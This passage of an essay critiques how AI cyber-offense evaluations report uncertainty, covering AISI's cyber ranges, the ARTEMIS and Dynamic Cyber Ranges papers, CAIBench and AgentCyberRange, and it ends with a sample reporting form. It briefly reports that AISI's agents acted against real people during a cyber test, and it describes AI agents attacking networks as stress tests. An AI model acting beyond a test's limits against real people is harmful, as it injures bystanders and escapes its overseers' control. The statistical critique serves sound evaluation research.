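AISI treats its narrow tasks differently. It estimates each model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes 80% of the time. To estimate the uncertainty, AISI used 1,000 hierarchical resamples. Each one draws whole tasks with replacement, as the Python library evalci does with clusters, and then also draws runs from each chosen task. The middle 95% of the results form the outer band.

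This structure is also right for repeated attacks, with defender teams in place of tasks. For the five invented teams, hierarchical resampling gives a standard error of about 12.8 points, much closer to the corrected 13.5 than to the naive 4.9. It is still slightly too small, for the same reason that the other bootstrap intervals from five teams are too narrow.

Resampling also can't produce failures if the data contain none. AISI's suite has six tasks estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. If a model either always solves or always fails each such task, these results count as only six trials. The share of such tasks that the model could solve might then be as low as 61% (the one-sided 95% lower limit). AISI warned that these models had reached the limit of what the suite could measure.

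AISI left its ranges out of the time-horizon estimates because it had only two of them. In its later comparison of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) with closed ones, it again called the evidence from ranges weaker, because there were fewer ranges than tasks. There, AISI gave each model 5 attempts at each of 70 tasks, and its conclusions held when it repeated the comparison on 96 tasks with a larger budget.

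AISI also checked whether its trend depended on any single model. It estimated that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months, and leaving out one model at a time gave estimates from 4.1 to 5.0 months. An evaluator can do the same with defender teams. Leaving out one of the five invented teams at a time gives average success rates from 30% (without team A) to 49% (without team E). The jackknife, the standard way to turn these five averages into a standard error, gives 13.5 percentage points, the same as the corrected clustered standard error.

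### Rankings and ratios from single runs

The ARTEMIS paper's abstract accurately reports that ARTEMIS placed second overall and outperformed nine of the ten professionals, but this result is for the better of two configurations. The better one used a mixture of models and scored 95.2 points, while the other used GPT-5 throughout, scored 53.2, and beat only five professionals. The researchers ran each configuration once for 16 hours and scored the first 10 hours.

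If ARTEMIS were no better or worse than a professional recruited in the same way, it would be equally likely to finish in any of the 11 places and would come first or second 18% of the time. With two such configurations, at least one would beat nine or more of the ten professionals 32% of the time. The ranking is therefore compatible with an agent of average professional skill, but also with a much better one.

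Lin and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were too small for adequately powered hypothesis tests. They were less careful in explaining differences between agents. On the live network, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 scored 53.2, compared with 38.6 and 19.4 for GPT-5 in two other scaffolds, and the researchers wrote that these differences demonstrate the effect of the scaffold. When ARTEMIS beat one of the same scaffolds by 48.6% to 45.9% on Cybench, a standard set of hacking puzzles, they attributed the gap to sampling variance. The gaps on the live network are larger, but each agent ran only once there, so the researchers could not tell how much of the difference was due to chance.

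The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved actions that they would normally have blocked, so they did not defend the network as they would in a real attack. They also worked with the researchers to patch the weaknesses that participants found. If any patches went in before the last participant had finished, later participants faced a harder network than earlier ones.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* is more misleading, mostly because it reports ranges of results that look like uncertainty intervals. Its abstract gives the attacker's success with defenders present as 0–55%. These are the lowest and highest results from a selection of conditions that leaves out those where the defense failed. In the paper's own results, with a defender on a single machine, the attacker still captured 4 of 6 flags on one network (67%) and up to 21 of 30 on another (70%). When the smaller model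 alias2-mini defended the enterprise range, the attacker took 11 of 13 machines. The 55% appears to be the 6 machines the attacker took against Opus 4.6 divided by the 11 it took without a defender.

The abstract also claims that alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but this compares about 20 minutes in one run with about two hours in another. The claim that the two models defended equally well on the smaller networks also relies on single runs. When the defenders covered every machine, the attacker captured nothing against either model, but it had only one attempt in each case, and a single failure can't rule out any success rate below 95%.

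Some results in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* are the best of several attempts. On Dante, a practice network of 15 machines, Opus 4.5 captured 8 of 27 flags in its best of 10 runs. Eight of those runs had ended early because of technical failures. For normally distributed results, the best of 10 runs is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.6 for the best of 2, so reporting the best run favors models that get more attempts. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* discloses the selection and the failures in notes under the results, and excludes a run that captured 19 flags because the agent had found published solutions online. The abstract alone doesn't give readers enough information to judge the results.

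A large number of test items can mislead in a similar way if most of them measure something other than the result being reported. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) combines five kinds of test, with over 10,000 items in total. About 10,000 of these come from one multiple-choice quiz, while the four sets of hands-on hacking puzzles contain 117. The abstract gives a success rate of 20–40% in attack-and-defence contests, without specifying whether the range covers models, contests or repeated runs. The 10,000 quiz items make the average quiz score precise, but they do not make the 20–40% figure more precise.

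### Rates over several attempts

Liu and colleagues reported each system's success rate on its first attempt, its average success rate over three attempts, and the share of tasks it solved in at least one of the three. On the ranges, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 31.71%, 31.71% and 43.90%.

Comparing first-attempt rates with the average of three attempts shows how unreliable a single run is. On the first attempt, Qwen-3.7-Max came second with 19.51% and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for fourth with 12.20%. On the average, Opus 4.7 came second with 15.04% and Qwen dropped to third with 13.02%. GPT-5.5 led on every measure, but most of the other rankings depend on which measure is used.

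The percentages are given to two decimal places, but they match fractions of only 41 tasks (31.71% is 13 out of 41). The tasks are spread over eight ranges, and many form chains in which the agent must take over one machine to reach the next. If ρ were 0.3 for outcomes on the same range, the 123 outcomes (41 tasks, three attempts each) would carry about as much information as 23 independent trials, and the margin of error on GPT-5.5's 32% would be roughly 23 points either way. The true ρ could be higher, since the leading systems took over nearly everything on some ranges and got no further than the entry point on others.

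The share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts also suggests that attempts at the same task are dependent. If every task had the same 31.71% chance of being solved in each attempt, GPT-5.5 would have solved about 68% of them at least once. It solved 44%, because it tended to solve the same tasks each time.

AgentCyberRange reports no confidence intervals, but its design is one of the best in the table. It has eight ranges where most evaluators have one or two, it cleans up the range after each run, and it graphs each range's results separately. A reader could calculate a t interval from the average rates for the eight ranges, or compare two systems range by range.

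A rate for "at least once" means little without the number of attempts. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, lists among the key outcomes in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. An agent with only a 10% chance per attempt would solve a challenge at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. Irregular also reports that success on real software and hardware rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. The summary gives no counts with these percentages. The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, which suggests either that the groups are small or that the difficulty ratings don't match what models find difficult, and the counts would help readers decide which.

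### Lost runs and changed conditions

Evaluators also have to account for runs that didn't finish. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. For attacks on that range, 12 out of 12 gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of 78%, and 11 out of 11 gives 76%. Because the lost run was reported, readers can also count it as a failure, which lowers the limit for GPT-6 Astra to 66%.

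AgentCyberRange left 12 runs out of Claude Opus 4.7's success rate because the model refused to attack. Three attempts on each of eight ranges make 24 runs, so the 15% may be based on as few as 12. Excluding refusals is harder to justify than excluding server crashes, because a refusal is part of how the model behaves. Leaving refusals out gives a better estimate of what the model could do without its safeguards, while counting them as failures gives a better estimate of what a criminal would get from it. AgentCyberRange reports the number of refusals but could have reported both rates.

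Conditions can also change between evaluations. In August 2026, AISI reported that its agents had acted against real people during a cyber test, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI announced that most testing could resume with tighter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. If an older model could look things up online and a newer one could not, the difference between their scores would combine the effects of the model and the rules, and more runs could not separate them. Every result should therefore be reported with its date and the agent's tools.

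AISI has also changed its ranges but has not yet added a defender team. In April it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but in December Zero Energy still had nobody responding to alerts. Help Net Security reports that Windows features that protect stored passwords were also switched off because they did not work well on the simulated machines. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside. This would show how much the router mistake helped the models, but the results would still come from one network.

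### When counts are better than an interval

For a test on a single range, "3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones" can be less misleading than a percentage with an interval. It names the range and lets readers calculate an interval for it. "30% (95% confidence interval 11% to 60%)" is also correct for that range, but it could lead readers to assume that the agent would succeed at most 60% of the time on similar networks. No formula can calculate an interval for similar networks from results on one range.

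Counts are also adequate for claims that something is possible. AISI concluded from its April results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and one success would have been enough to show this. AISI added that it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a similar warning about Zero Energy from Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who said the results were not proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or evidence that it could evade a capable security team.

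The objection is that people misread counts. "12 of 12" sounds like "always", even though the agent's true success rate on Zero Energy could be below 80%. A pooled count also hides differences between teams. The total for the five invented teams, "40 of 100", doesn't show that one team lost 16 times and another once. Counts should therefore be given separately for each team or range. If there is only one range, the count should come with a lower or upper limit, labelled as a limit for that range.

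By this standard, AISI's reports on its ranges are careful, except that they treat the jump from 3 to 6 too confidently. AgentCyberRange does not report uncertainty between ranges but publishes most of what a reader needs to estimate it. The ARTEMIS paper acknowledges its small samples but misleadingly attributes differences between single runs to a cause. The abstract of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* is the most misleading, although the paper's detailed tables let readers correct the impression.

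### A reporting form

An evaluator can prevent most of these problems by filling in one short form and publishing it next to the headline result. Here it is for the five invented teams, with some further invented details about how the laboratory ran the test:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When teams like these five defend this network, the agent breaks in 40% of the time |
| Agent | One model version and one scaffold, with the same instructions, tools and time limit in every run |
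| Defender teams | 5, all contractors the laboratory already worked with, so not a random sample |
| Ranges | 1 network, with an identical copy for each team |
| Sessions and runs | 4 sessions of 5 runs per team, 100 runs in all, none lost or excluded |
| Resets | Network restored from a snapshot before every run; the teams kept their memories and their alert rules |
| Order | One run at a time against each team; against team B, successes fell from 5 in the first session to 1 in the last (p = 0.007) |
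| Outcomes by team | A 16 of 20, B 12 of 20, C 7 of 20, D 4 of 20, E 1 of 20 |
| Intraclass correlation (ρ) | 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.81; the 100 runs are worth about 14 independent trials (6 to 32) |
| Interval and method | 2% to 78%, a 95% t interval on the five team rates with 4 degrees of freedom, chosen before the test |
| Effect of leaving out one team | The average moves between 30% and 49% |
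| Not covered by the interval | Other networks, other agents, and teams recruited in another way |

The laboratory would attach the results of every session and each team's log of changes to its alert rules.

An evaluator with a single range and no defenders can use the same form. For the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint on The Last Ones, the claim would be that it finishes this range in about 6 of 10 attempts, based on 0 teams, 1 range and 10 runs, with an interval of 31% to 83%. The entry for ρ would be "cannot be estimated", and the last line would list every other network.
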